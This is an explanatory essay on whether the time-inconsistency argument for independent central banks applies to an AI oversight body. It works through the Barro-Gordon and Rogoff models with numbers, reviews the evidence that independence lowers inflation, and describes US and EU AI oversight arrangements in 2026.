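# Does the time-inconsistency case for central bank independence apply to AI oversight?

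## Central banks, AI overseers and the question between them

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money. Examples include the Federal Reserve (the Fed) in the United States, the Bank of England in the UK, and the European Central Bank in the euro area. A central bank's main tool is a short-term interest rate. When the bank raises the rate, borrowing costs more, households and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly. When it cuts the rate, spending and hiring pick up, and inflation tends to rise afterwards. Central banks also lend to solvent banks that run short of cash, and many supervise banks.

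In most rich democracies, elected politicians don't set that interest rate. They have handed the job to a delegate, meaning an official or body that makes a decision elected officials could have kept for themselves. The best-known argument for doing so is that a government in charge of interest rates will be tempted to break its promise of low inflation, and everyone knows it. Governments are now working out who, if anyone, should have the power to inspect and block the most capable AI systems, which raises the question of whether the same argument is a reason to make whoever holds that power independent of politicians too.

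### What independence consists of

Central banks are independent in how they pursue goals that others set. The economist Wilkins (2026), in *Central Bank Independence*, defines independence as operational freedom to use lawful policy tools in pursuit of a clear mandate from the public, together with hard accountability. Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (2025) finds this division of labour in nearly all major capitalist democracies. Congress set the Fed's goals (maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates) and could change them, or take away the Fed's independence, by passing a law.

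The rest of the Fed's independence comes from fairly mundane rules about jobs and money. The president nominates the seven members of its Board of Governors, and the Senate confirms them. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms and the chair a four-year one, according to the Fed, and no elected official or member of the administration may sit on the Board. Because the terms are staggered, a president can remake the Board only slowly. Kevin Warsh replaced Jerome Powell as chair when Powell's term ended in May 2026, but Powell stayed on as a governor, and his term in that role lasts until January 2028. Five of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents also vote on interest rates, and the White House doesn't appoint them.

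Removing a governor early is even harder. The president needs a "cause", which Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Fed, takes to mean serious misconduct, not a disagreement about policy. (The Supreme Court stripped this for-cause protection from members of other independent agencies in June 2026.) The Fed also covers its expenses from its own income, which is mostly interest on government securities, and passes the remainder to the Treasury, so Congress can't use the annual budget to put pressure on it.

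Insulation is the usual word for this legal and financial protection from day-to-day political control. Kohn doesn't think the law is enough without habits such as appointing qualified people and not dismissing them over interest rate decisions.

All of that applies to monetary policy. The Fed also supervises nearly 3,800 bank holding companies, and it is less independent in that role. In February 2025 President Trump ordered White House review of what independent agencies do, exempting the Fed's monetary policy but not its bank supervision. Kohn thinks some difference of this kind is proper, because regulation affects some firms and sectors much more than others and is therefore more political. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence* (2026) also describes the link between independence and good results as less clear for regulation than for monetary policy.

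Neither source is about AI, but the point still applies. An AI overseer would inspect particular companies and delay particular products, which is much more like supervising banks than setting an interest rate. Anyone who applies the central-bank argument to AI is therefore drawing on the half of the Fed's work that resembles AI oversight less.

### The argument about promises

A teacher who wants her class to learn algebra announces an exam for Friday. If the students study, they have learned the material by Friday morning, and holding the exam would only make work for everyone, so she is better off cancelling it. But students who know this teacher can predict that on Monday, and they don't study. Governments have the same problem with inflation. A government promises to keep inflation low, and workers and firms agree wages and prices on that basis. The government is then tempted to create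 surprise inflation (inflation above what people expected when they set those wages and prices), because it makes labour cheap relative to the goods that firms sell, and employment rises for a while. But people anticipate this and build higher inflation into their wages from the start, so the country ends up with the inflation and without the extra jobs. Economists call this extra inflation an inflation bias.

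Nobody in that story is foolish, impatient or corrupt, and the teacher wants the same thing on Friday as she did on Monday. Her problem is time inconsistency, which arises when the best policy to announce in advance stops being best for the same policymaker, with the same goals, once others have acted on it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott developed the idea in the 1970s, and it was part of the work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2004. According to the Nobel Prize press release, they explained how economies get stuck in high inflation even though price stability is the stated objective. *Central bank independence* (Bailey, 2026), by the Governor of the Bank of England, traces the modern form of independence to the inflation of the 1970s.

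If governments can't bind themselves, one way to solve the problem is to give the decision to somebody who feels less temptation, or none. This is how time inconsistency leads to a case for independence. The case rests on incentives, though it's easy to mistake it for a claim about expertise. The Congressional Research Service says explicitly that the economic argument doesn't assume technocrats know better, only that they face different incentives once they are insulated from politicians. AI makes the confusion tempting because so few people understand the systems. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), for example, treats central banks as the most developed model for giving authority to someone who knows more than the people overseeing them. That may well be right, but the argument for putting experts in charge is a separate one, and its strength doesn't depend on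 whether governments keep their promises.

### Four problems that people run together

Popular arguments for central bank independence tend to mix different problems. Kovner (2026), in *Resisting the Siren Song of Easy Money*, grounds independence in theories of time inconsistency, but the next sentence describes politicians who favour short-term growth because they want to win re-election. Her everyday examples, Odysseus tied to the mast and the screen-time limit on a phone, involve people guarding against their own future cravings, with nobody else acting on an announcement. Ben Bernanke, in a 2010 speech as Fed chair that Brookings quotes, also warned of employment gains that help in an election campaign and then disappear. Mixing these problems does little harm in monetary policy, because one institution may address both time inconsistency and electoral pressure. The distinction matters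 more for AI, where the two problems need different remedies.

Take time inconsistency first, in its strict sense. Suppose a government announces that it will block any model that fails a certain safety test. The point of the threat is to make developers (the companies that build the most capable systems) spend money on safety early, while they're still designing the thing. Then a finished model fails the test by a little. The early spending has either happened or it hasn't, and no decision made now can change that. What's on the table is a useful product, a lot of sunk investment, perhaps a lead over a foreign rival, and a modest risk. The same officials, caring about safety exactly as much as before, may now prefer to let it through. Developers who expect this will spend less on safety to begin with. (If the model fails *badly*, the temptation goes away, because blocking it is worth doing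 on its own account.)

Short-sightedness means giving too little weight to later costs. A minister facing a spring election approves a model whose dangers will take five years to show, because by then they will be somebody else's problem. This can go wrong even if no one relied on a promise. If nobody ever listened to government announcements, time inconsistency would vanish, since there would be no expectations to exploit, but short-sightedness would remain. Conversely, the algebra teacher can care about her students' whole lives and still want to cancel on Friday. A 14-year term therefore directly addresses short-sightedness, but it may not do much about time inconsistency, except insofar as a patient official worries about whether anyone will believe her next time.

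Another reason for AI oversight, and probably the most ordinary one, is harm imposed on others, which economists call an externality. For example, a developer might sell a model that makes it much easier to break into hospital computers. The developer makes money and its customers are happy, but the hospitals, which had no part in the sale, are harmed. Even a company that plans decades ahead and never breaks its word could find this profitable. This problem supports rules, inspections and liability. It isn't by itself a reason to make the inspector independent of elected officials, who may be perfectly willing to protect hospitals because patients vote.

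Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. For example, testers who hope for jobs at the companies whose models they test might go easy on borderline results. Funding can have the same effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from July 2026, discusses proposals for an industry-funded AI body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The closest comparison it gives for companies that pay their own evaluators is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA guards against this by giving public members a majority on its board, but the worry there is "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's attention wanders.

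Some people think the risk of capture is a reason not to create a central AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this argument and adds that many other groups would lobby the regulator too, such as licensed professionals who want a rule requiring a licensed human to review any AI work that competes with theirs. The second worry is fair, but it concerns ordinary interest-group pressure rather than capture, since the professionals aren't the regulated industry.

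### What an AI overseer would do, and what exists

An AI overseer is a public or publicly supervised body with power to inspect, restrict or block advanced AI systems. Much of its work would come before release. Under the FINRA-style scheme that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in July 2026, companies would submit models up to thirty days ahead for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations piece identifies two practical weaknesses. Companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, so an evaluator sees only what they choose to show. There is also no settled science of testing. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models, and systems change between measurements. A central bank's critics have an easier task, since a legislator with a staff economist can check whether inflation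 hit the target.

As of December 2026, no federal body in the United States has a general power to block an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills in Congress would create a regulator with that power. In June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), telling agencies to design a voluntary framework. Through it, developers can give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The same section of the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

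In practice, the framework looks less voluntary than that. The administration finalised it in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, still hadn't published it in September. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Hashim and his colleagues write that a bill to require approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

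The government has also shown that it can stop a particular model when it wants to. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" over vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic then had to disable its new models (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). This power is real, but it is an export power that officials turned to another use, not a standing system of review. The most recent step, in early December, was softer. Six companies agreed with a White House task force to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but the pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor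 model safety'*).

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no statutory power to block them.

In the United States, the president and his appointees therefore make what decisions there are about AI. No independent body yet holds that power, so there is none to protect. British monetary policy worked in roughly the same way before 1997, when the Chancellor of the Exchequer still set interest rates.

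### What remains open

Hardly anyone has applied the time-inconsistency argument directly to AI, which leaves two questions open. The first is whether elected officials face a comparable temptation. They would have to announce a policy, see developers or the public act on it, and then prefer to do something else even though their goals hadn't changed. Neglecting AI safety, whether in general or before elections, isn't enough. Such a reversal could happen, as with the model that narrowly fails its test, but it might be a small part of what goes wrong.

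The other question is whether an AI overseer needs more protection from the officials who appoint it or from the companies it inspects. The textbook argument for central bank independence treats politicians as the danger. By Kovner's account, Congress in 1913 was perhaps equally or more concerned with limiting the influence of the federal government, Wall Street investors and the banks. Long terms and protection from removal without cause defend an overseer against a president, but they don't stop a developer from hiring the overseer's best staff or deciding which models it gets to see.

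## How surprise inflation leads to a conservative central banker

Economists built the textbook argument in three steps between 1977 and 1985. Kydland and Prescott set out the problem of the broken promise. Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out how much inflation this produces and what might hold it down. Kenneth Rogoff then suggested giving the decision to somebody who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The model behind these steps is small enough to work through by hand, and doing so with numbers shows the drawbacks of each remedy, which are easy to miss when the argument is in words.

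### Wages first, inflation second

Most of the argument depends on workers and firms signing wage contracts before the policymaker chooses inflation. Unexpectedly high inflation then lowers the real wage, so firms hire more people, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) explains. If inflation is as expected, wages already allow for it, and unemployment stays at its normal level even if inflation is 10%.

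People in the model forecast inflation by working out what the policymaker will want to do once the wage contracts are signed. Economists call this rational expectations. The argument in Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) requires only that people can partly predict how policy will respond to events, not that they have perfect foresight.

The policymaker also needs a reason to want unemployment below its normal level. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) points to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which discourage some work that would be worth doing. Normal unemployment is therefore higher than would be best for everyone. Without some such distortion, extra jobs would bring no benefit, and the policymaker would not be tempted to create surprise inflation.

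Surprise inflation can add jobs, and it also shrinks the real value of what the government owes. A companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), put this second gain at about $10 billion for each percentage point of surprise inflation in the United States in 1981. Any benefit that comes from surprising people after they have committed themselves will produce the same problem.

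### A promise of zero inflation

Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), in *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, set out the standard model in a simple form. It has two parts, and the first is a measure of how bad a year is for the public:

loss = ½ × (unemployment − target)² + ½ × θ × (inflation)²

The target is the unemployment rate that would be best for everyone, and it lies k points below normal. The weight on inflation relative to unemployment is θ (theta). Because both terms are squared, large misses matter much more than small ones. In the second part of the model, unemployment falls one point below normal for each point of surprise inflation.

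Now consider the policymaker's choice once workers and firms have signed their contracts. A little more inflation moves unemployment closer to the target, and the benefit of that is proportional to the remaining gap, which is k minus the surprise so far. The cost is proportional to θ times the inflation there already is. The policymaker adds inflation until the two are equal:

θ × inflation = k − surprise inflation

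If people foresee the choice, there is no surprise. The last term is then zero, which leaves:

inflation = k / θ

Unemployment is exactly where it would have been with no inflation at all.

Suppose that k is 2 and θ is 0.5. A government promises zero inflation, everyone believes it, and it keeps its word. Unemployment stays at its normal rate, two points above the target, and the loss is 2. If the government instead breaks the promise after people have relied on it, its best choice is inflation of 1.33%, which takes unemployment most of the way to the target and lowers the loss to 0.67. Barro and Gordon call this reduction in loss the temptation, which here is 2 minus 0.67, or 1.33.

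Workers can make the same calculation. If they expect inflation of 1.33%, the policymaker's best choice rises to 2.22%, and if they expect 2.22%, it rises to 2.81%. Expected and actual inflation stop rising at 4%, where inflation already does so much harm that adding more isn't worth it. Unemployment is back at normal and the loss is 6, three times what it was when the policymaker kept the promise.

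Once workers have built 4% inflation into their wages, zero inflation would be lower than they expected. Unemployment would go four points above normal, and the loss would be 18. Given what people expect, delivering 4% is therefore the policymaker's best option. Barro and Gordon compare advising such a government to keep prices stable with advising firms to produce more output from the same inputs.

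### A delegate who minds inflation more

The solution that most influenced central banks was to change who sets monetary policy. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who doesn't share its goals and puts "too large" a weight on inflation. Economists call such a central banker "conservative", a term that here has nothing to do with party politics.

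Suppose society appoints a central banker whose weight on inflation, θ, is 2, four times society's own. Workers know her views, so they expect inflation of 1%, and she delivers it. By society's weights, the loss is 2.25, far below the 6 under the minister she replaces and only slightly above the loss from a kept promise of zero inflation. She doesn't need to be more capable or more honest than the minister. If people believed her promise of zero inflation, she would break it too, but by 0.67 percentage points instead of the minister's 1.33.

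All of this assumes that the government leaves the central banker alone, but it has a reason to interfere. When workers expect 1% inflation, a minister with society's weights would prefer 2%, which would cut the year's loss from 2.25 to 1.5. So the minister is still tempted to raise inflation, but now has to overrule or replace the central banker to do it. If workers expect that to happen, inflation goes back to 4%.

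Rogoff later recalled that referees made roughly this objection to his paper, saying that an independent central bank was only a veil that the government could strip away whenever convenient. He answered that setting up such a bank creates friction, which might be enough to make the commitment credible. On this view, much of the commitment comes from long terms and for-cause protection, because they make it hard for the minister to dismiss a conservative central banker.

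### Why she shouldn't be too conservative

So far nothing unexpected has happened to the economy. Suppose now that oil prices jump after workers and firms have signed their contracts, and that unemployment would rise by three points if the policymaker did nothing. The policymaker can see the shock and respond to it. Workers couldn't have allowed for the shock in their contracts, so this time extra inflation does save jobs.

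An official with society's weights would raise inflation from its usual 4% to 6%, and unemployment would rise by one point instead of three. The conservative delegate raises inflation only from 1% to 2%, and unemployment rises by two points. A policymaker lets a share θ / (1 + θ) of any shock reach unemployment, which is one-third with society's weights and two-thirds with hers. After a favorable shock, she also lets unemployment fall further than society would. Jobs are therefore less secure under her, even though average unemployment is the same.

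This is why Rogoff concludes that the ideal delegate's weight on inflation is "large, but finite". A delegate who cared only about inflation would keep average inflation at zero but let every shock fall entirely on jobs. If the delegate gave jobs a little weight, average inflation would rise slightly above zero, which would do almost no harm because the loss depends on the square of inflation. The delegate would also soften every shock a little, and the first bit of softening does the most good. Giving jobs a little weight is therefore always better than giving them none.

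The same reasoning applies to an official who shares society's weights. She handles shocks exactly as society would like, so making her slightly more conservative barely worsens her response to them, but it lowers an inflation rate of 4%, which is high enough to hurt. The best delegate is therefore somewhere between society and the fanatic, depending on how large the shocks are. If their standard deviation is two points, the best θ in this example is about 2.1. Larger shocks lower it, because a central banker who won't respond to them does more harm.

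### Good intentions and elections

Before the delegate is introduced, everyone in this model wants the same thing. The policymaker minimises the public's loss, yet still produces a result three times worse than keeping a promise would have. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out how surprising this is. Complaints about a government are easy to explain if the ruler is greedy or citizens want conflicting things, but Kydland and Prescott found a failure in a society of identical households.

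Kydland and Prescott also rule out short-sightedness. Their policymaker takes the whole future into account, and they say explicitly that officials don't need to be "stupid or evil" for the argument to work. What is missing is a way to make next year's policymaker count the effect of next year's inflation on this year's wage bargain. (They give examples from outside monetary policy too, such as patents.)

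Good intentions can even make the outcome worse. Suppose a minister cares deeply about the unemployed and so puts half as much weight on inflation as the public does. Inflation rises to 8%, but employment doesn't increase. Replacing a bad minister with a kind one therefore doesn't help, and neither does showing that ministers are kind.

Elections add a motive that the basic model leaves out, because the government wants to stay in office and the public doesn't share that goal. In an extension of their model, Dziuda and Pflueger assume that voters can't observe a government's competence directly and judge it by unemployment. A government might therefore quietly raise inflation before the vote, to lower unemployment and look more competent than it is. Voters know this and discount for it, so the tactic wins no elections. But voters would presumably also discount the record of a government that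 didn't raise inflation, making it look less competent than it is.

In the earlier example, an election acts roughly like a larger k. If a campaign makes the government behave as though the target were three points below normal instead of two, inflation rises to 6% and the public's loss rises from 6 to 11. Long fixed terms guard mainly against this extra bias.

Dziuda and Pflueger's main result is that a politician who cares only about re-election will want the most inflation-averse central banker available, even one who is more inflation-averse than is good for society. Voters in the model choose between a mediocre incumbent, whose faults they know, and a challenger who might be much worse. A tough central bank keeps inflation down under the incumbent but does little to cushion the damage a really bad challenger would cause, so electing the challenger becomes riskier.

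Dziuda and Pflueger use Ronald Reagan as an example. He backed Paul Volcker, the Fed chair and a well-known opponent of inflation, and reappointed him in 1983. But Reagan and his team had also pressed Volcker, at least once, not to raise interest rates before the 1982 midterm elections. In data on 20 developed countries from 1980 to 1998, a price-stability mandate one standard deviation stricter is associated with a 7.5-percentage-point higher chance of the leader's re-election. Dziuda and Pflueger don't treat this as proof of causation. Their theory also assumes that incumbents choose the central banker before they know how competent they themselves will turn out to be, which is more plausible early in a term. Still, it suggests that letting politicians appoint the central banker may be less dangerous than letting them pressure her afterwards.

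### Other ways to keep the promise

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules rather than a conservative delegate, and they wanted the rules to be simple enough for the public to notice when a policymaker broke one. They suggested that Congress might legislate these rules, with any change taking effect only after two years. The delay would make inflation much less of a surprise, since many workers and firms would have time to agree new wages before the change took effect.

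In the model, a rule of zero inflation whatever happens gives the same result as the fanatic does. It removes the inflation bias but doesn't help when oil prices jump. In the example, once shocks have a standard deviation above about 3.5 points, society would be better off with no rule and 4% inflation. A more detailed rule would specify the right response to every shock, but someone would have to list the shocks in advance. Writing such a rule is even harder if the central bank knows things about the economy that outsiders can't check. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies how much discretion a rule should leave in that case. According to *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (González-Páramo, 2024), no central bank follows a monetary rule, although the behaviour of some has matched one fairly well for a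 time.

Reputation can make a government keep its promise without a law. In Barro and Gordon's version, people trust the government as long as it did what they expected last time. If it cheats, they expect high inflation for one period and then trust it again. With the numbers above, cheating reduces the government's loss by 1.33 this year but increases it by 4 next year, when people expect 4% inflation and get it. The government will therefore keep its promise of zero inflation if it gives next year's losses at least a third of the weight it gives this year's.

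That is probably too optimistic. Barro and Gordon use a slightly different loss function, in which each extra point of surprise inflation brings the same benefit, and a promise of zero inflation is then never quite believable. The lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is somewhere between zero and the rate it would choose with no reputation to protect. If it gives next year half the weight of this year, the lowest credible rate is a third of that no-reputation rate. The less weight it gives next year, the closer inflation gets to the no-reputation rate. Elections therefore do damage here too, because a minister who expects to be out of office by next year has little reason to protect a reputation that someone else will inherit.

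In this theory, people could just as well stay suspicious for five years as for one, and each length gives a different answer. Barro and Gordon admit they have no satisfactory way to choose between them. They also note that the mechanism can't work if everyone knows when the game will end. In the last period the government has no future trust to lose, so it cheats. Everyone expects this, which removes the government's reason to behave in the period before, and so on back to the start.

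Carl Walsh, another economist, proposed a performance contract in 1995. The government sets an inflation target and attaches rewards and penalties to it, then lets the central banker decide how to meet it. In the model, take an official with society's own weights and dock her 2 units for every point of inflation (and pay her 2 for every point by which prices fall). The penalty equals k, so it exactly cancels the gain from the first bit of surprise inflation. She has no reason to cheat, people expect zero, and she still responds to shocks just as society would want. With shocks that have a standard deviation of two points, the arrangements compare like this:

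| Who decides | Average inflation | Share of a shock left in unemployment | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official with society's weights | 4% | one-third | 6.67 |
| Conservative delegate (θ = 2) | 1% | two-thirds | 3.25 |
| Fixed rule of zero inflation | 0% | all of it | 4.00 |
| Official under a performance contract | 0% | one-third | 2.67 |

In theory the contract is clearly better. But the government has to enforce it, and a government that welcomes surprise inflation when it happens may not want to punish the official who caused it. González-Páramo likewise argues that the contract solves the problem only if people trust the government to honour it. New Zealand adopted a version with penalties up to dismissal of the governor.

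A conservative central banker may also be useful even where a contract exists. *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored* (Herrendorf and Lockwood) considers wage-setters who learn something about a shock before they sign wage agreements. The inflation bias then varies with the shock, so a flat penalty is the wrong size most of the time. If no contract or target can remove this variation, a delegate with a higher θ is still worth appointing.

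Few countries have used any of these remedies in its pure form. González-Páramo names the pre-1998 Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, as the main example of Rogoff's conservative central banker. The arrangement that spread from the late 1980s borrows from several of the remedies and combines a price-stability mandate with independence and accountability.

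## How well the argument holds for money itself

There is fairly good evidence that countries with independent central banks tend to have lower inflation, but much weaker evidence that independence lowers inflation by solving time inconsistency. A finance minister deciding whether to make the central bank independent doesn't need to know how independence lowers inflation, but the mechanism matters to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement for AI, because it will work there only if the reasons it works for central banks also apply to AI.

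### Independence and inflation

The best-known evidence is a scatterplot of sixteen rich countries. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared average inflation with an index of each central bank's legal freedom to pursue its goals and use its tools. Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook version of the plot, gives the inflation figures as averages for 1955 to 1988. Countries with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected growth or unemployment.

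Results like this influenced the reforms of the time, according to *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, Guy Debelle's 2017 speech for the Reserve Bank of Australia. He and Stanley Fischer concluded that inflation is likely to be lower where the government sets the goal and the central bank controls the instruments.

Sixteen countries is a small sample, and the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that such samples mix years of fixed exchange rates with years of floating ones. A country that ties its currency to the dollar largely takes on American inflation, so the wording of its central bank law shouldn't matter much.

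Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built an index of central banks' legal independence in 72 countries over four decades. They found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in advanced economies but not in developing countries. They also measured how often central banks changed governors, which they took as a sign of how independent the banks were in practice, and found that more frequent changes went with higher inflation in developing countries. But a government may sack its governor because inflation is high, so the turnover may be a result of inflation rather than a cause.

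*Central bank independence – why it matters* (Nagel, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Joachim Nagel is president of the Bundesbank, so he is hardly neutral, but he is candid about the disagreements in his footnotes. Most studies that allow for reverse causation or a hidden common cause still find that independence lowers inflation, though often by less than the early correlations suggested. In support, he cites, among other work, a meta-regression (a statistical analysis that pools earlier estimates) by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan. Yet in another paper covering more than 100 countries, the same two economists found a significant effect in only a minority of them. Two later studies split their samples by level of development, and one found the effect only in developing economies while the other found it only in advanced ones.

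So independence probably does lower inflation in many places, by an amount that depends a lot on the country. Part of the variation may come from the gap between law and practice. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, collected 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They rated how politically independent each governor looked on appointment, using the governor's ties to the government, press coverage and a survey of academic economists. (They contacted 587 economists, and 262 replied.)

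Ioannidou and colleagues found no trend toward more independent governors as the laws made central banks more independent. Where central banks had gained the freedom to set monetary policy, laws meant to shield the governor from politics were associated with more political appointments. A government that can no longer give orders to the central bank has more reason to care who runs it. Outside constraints, such as applying to join the EU or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, seem to have weakened this tendency.

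These appointments may affect inflation. When a governor was one standard deviation more independent on this index, inflation during their term was 0.46 percentage points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that causation could run the other way, because governments may prefer allies when inflation is high and the budget is under strain. Their study of market reactions is less exposed to that problem. Over the 11 days around an announcement, government bonds returned 0.12% more when the appointee was one standard deviation more independent.

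### Leaning on the central bank

Pressure on a sitting governor is harder to study because much of it happens in private. Thomas Drechsel's 2024 study of political pressure on the Fed, which Ioannidou and colleagues cite, found that 92% of presidents' meetings with Fed officials were with the chair. Dziuda and Pflueger cite work by Francesco Bianchi and colleagues arguing that pressure from the first Trump administration moved interest rates. They also cite Carola Binder's worldwide survey, which found that political pressure on central banks was uncommon.

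The usual example of the effects of political pressure is the 1970s, when Richard Nixon wanted easy money and Arthur Burns chaired the Fed. But a Mercatus Center paper on Burns points to his beliefs. He blamed unions and monopolies for inflation, doubted that monetary policy was the best tool against it, and wanted wage and price controls. In November 1970 he wrote in his diary that inflation in the middle of a recession was an entirely new problem, which the classical remedies wouldn't solve. The two accounts are compatible, since a chair who thinks high interest rates don't work has little reason to resist a president who dislikes them. They suggest different remedies, though, because independence helps against pressure from the president but also protects a chair with a mistaken theory.

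Recent American evidence fits the textbook argument badly in one respect. Two Bundesbank economists, Ivan Frankovic and Sören Karau, measured how markets moved around President Trump's posts about the Fed and selected press reports from 2025 on. According to Nagel, government bond yields fell, which suggests that investors expected looser policy. Share prices also fell, gold rose and the dollar weakened. If the main danger were an inflation bias, expected inflation should have risen too, but market measures of it fell slightly, if they moved at all. Nagel attributes this to investors' worries about American institutions in general. Political attacks on a central bank can evidently do damage without raising expected inflation.

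### Is anyone tempted to spring a surprise?

Alan Blinder, vice chair of the Fed from 1994 to 1996, has denied that central bankers are tempted to spring inflation surprises at all. In *Central Banking in a Democracy* (1996), he defends independence for three other reasons. Monetary policy takes a long time to work, so it needs patience. Fighting inflation hurts at once and helps only gradually, so politicians would be tempted to take quick gains and leave the harm for later. Monetary policy is also fairly technical. The first two reasons are about short-sightedness and the third is about expertise, and none of them requires anyone to have relied on a promise.

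At a conference in Jackson Hole in 1994, while he was at the Fed, Blinder suggested that a central bank could reduce unemployment by pushing total spending up to the economy's capacity, "but not further". An official who follows that advice aims for the normal rate of unemployment, not two points below it. In terms of the model, Blinder's denial therefore means that the gap k that tempts her is zero, and so is the inflation bias. She can share the public's dislike of inflation exactly, respond to oil shocks as the public would wish, and still deliver zero inflation on average. Society's average loss is 2.67, the same as under a performance contract, but nobody has to write or enforce one.

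McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues more generally that how strongly a central bank responds to shocks has no necessary connection with how much inflation it produces on average. A central bank can therefore respond flexibly and avoid the inflation bias, even if nothing binds it in advance.

A decent reply is that Blinder's evidence comes from people whom governments had already selected and insulated. If delegation works, those people shouldn't feel tempted, so we can infer little from their evidence about what a minister would do with the same powers. And if taxes and benefits do keep unemployment too high, an official who aims for the normal unemployment rate gives up a gain each time, so wage-setters need a reason to trust her to keep doing it.

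The delays in monetary policy are another problem for the textbook argument. Blinder estimates that an interest rate decision takes more than two years to affect inflation. Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year delay before a change in the rules took effect. Interest rate decisions are public, so many workers and firms should have time to adjust even without an imposed delay. Employment responds sooner, in perhaps a year or two, so a government could benefit from the extra jobs before inflation rises. But a government that does this to win an election is showing ordinary short-sightedness, which is a different problem from time inconsistency.

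The textbook argument also predicts that unemployment should swing more widely in countries with independent central banks, because Rogoff's conservative central banker lets more of each shock fall on jobs. Alesina and Summers found little evidence of that. Perhaps independent central bankers are more patient rather than especially conservative. Dziuda and Pflueger suggest instead that a tough central bank keeps governments in office for longer, and that fewer changes of government make unemployment steadier. In their model, the drawback is higher average unemployment, because more incompetent governments survive. Alesina and Summers found little evidence of higher average unemployment either.

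Bibow (2001), in *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence*, goes furthest and calls time inconsistency "a non-issue in real world monetary policy", but he doesn't conclude that central banks should take orders from ministers. He points out that John Maynard Keynes defended a form of independence in 1932, 45 years before Kydland and Prescott's paper. Keynes thought monetary policy was a difficult technique that needed experts, who should work towards goals set by the government and be open to outside criticism. Milton Friedman trusted governments far less, but he opposed independence because he thought it gave too much power to unelected individuals, who might also adopt the point of view of bankers.

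### Taking the power back

McCallum's other objection, which resembles the one Rogoff's referees raised, applies even if the temptation is real. He argues that delegation only relocates the commitment problem, because a government that can't be trusted to keep inflation low can't be trusted to leave the central banker alone either.

Rogoff's answer depends on the delegate being hard to overrule, and the model gives a rough idea of how hard. A minister who unexpectedly overrules the delegate with a θ of 2 reduces the year's loss by 0.75. She is safe if overruling her would harm the minister by more than that, through lost votes, a court case or a fall in the markets. A delegate who cares only about inflation needs stronger protection, because overruling her reduces the loss by 1.33.

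A large shock gives ministers more reason to overrule the delegate. In a year when oil prices would add three points to unemployment, overruling a delegate whose θ is 2 is worth 3, four times as much as in a quiet year. Protection that is ample in most years can therefore fail in a crisis. Blinder thinks elected officials should be able to reverse a central bank's decisions under extreme circumstances, because "delegated authority should be retrievable, not absolute". An override after a large shock may well be good for the public, since the conservative delegate does too little to offset shocks. But if workers think ministers will stretch the meaning of "extreme", they will expect more inflation and demand higher wages.

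Economists who have modelled the friction in reversing delegation disagree about how much it achieves. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, found that delegation doesn't solve the credibility problem if the government can change its mind at no cost. Adding a cost of replacing the central banker improved mediocre outcomes but made the best policy less credible. Driffill and Rotondi (2003), in *Delegation of monetary policy*, reply to McCallum that such costs allow more kinds of economy to sustain zero inflation. *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* also replies to McCallum, with an argument based on constitutional inertia and the separation of powers. *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* supports McCallum's position, concluding that replacement costs solve the problem only if the government is infinitely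 averse to changing the contract.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. No government is infinitely averse to anything, so delegation will never make the ideal policy perfectly safe. It can still make a bad policy harder to adopt, and independent central banks seem to have done roughly that.

### Why a politician would give up the power

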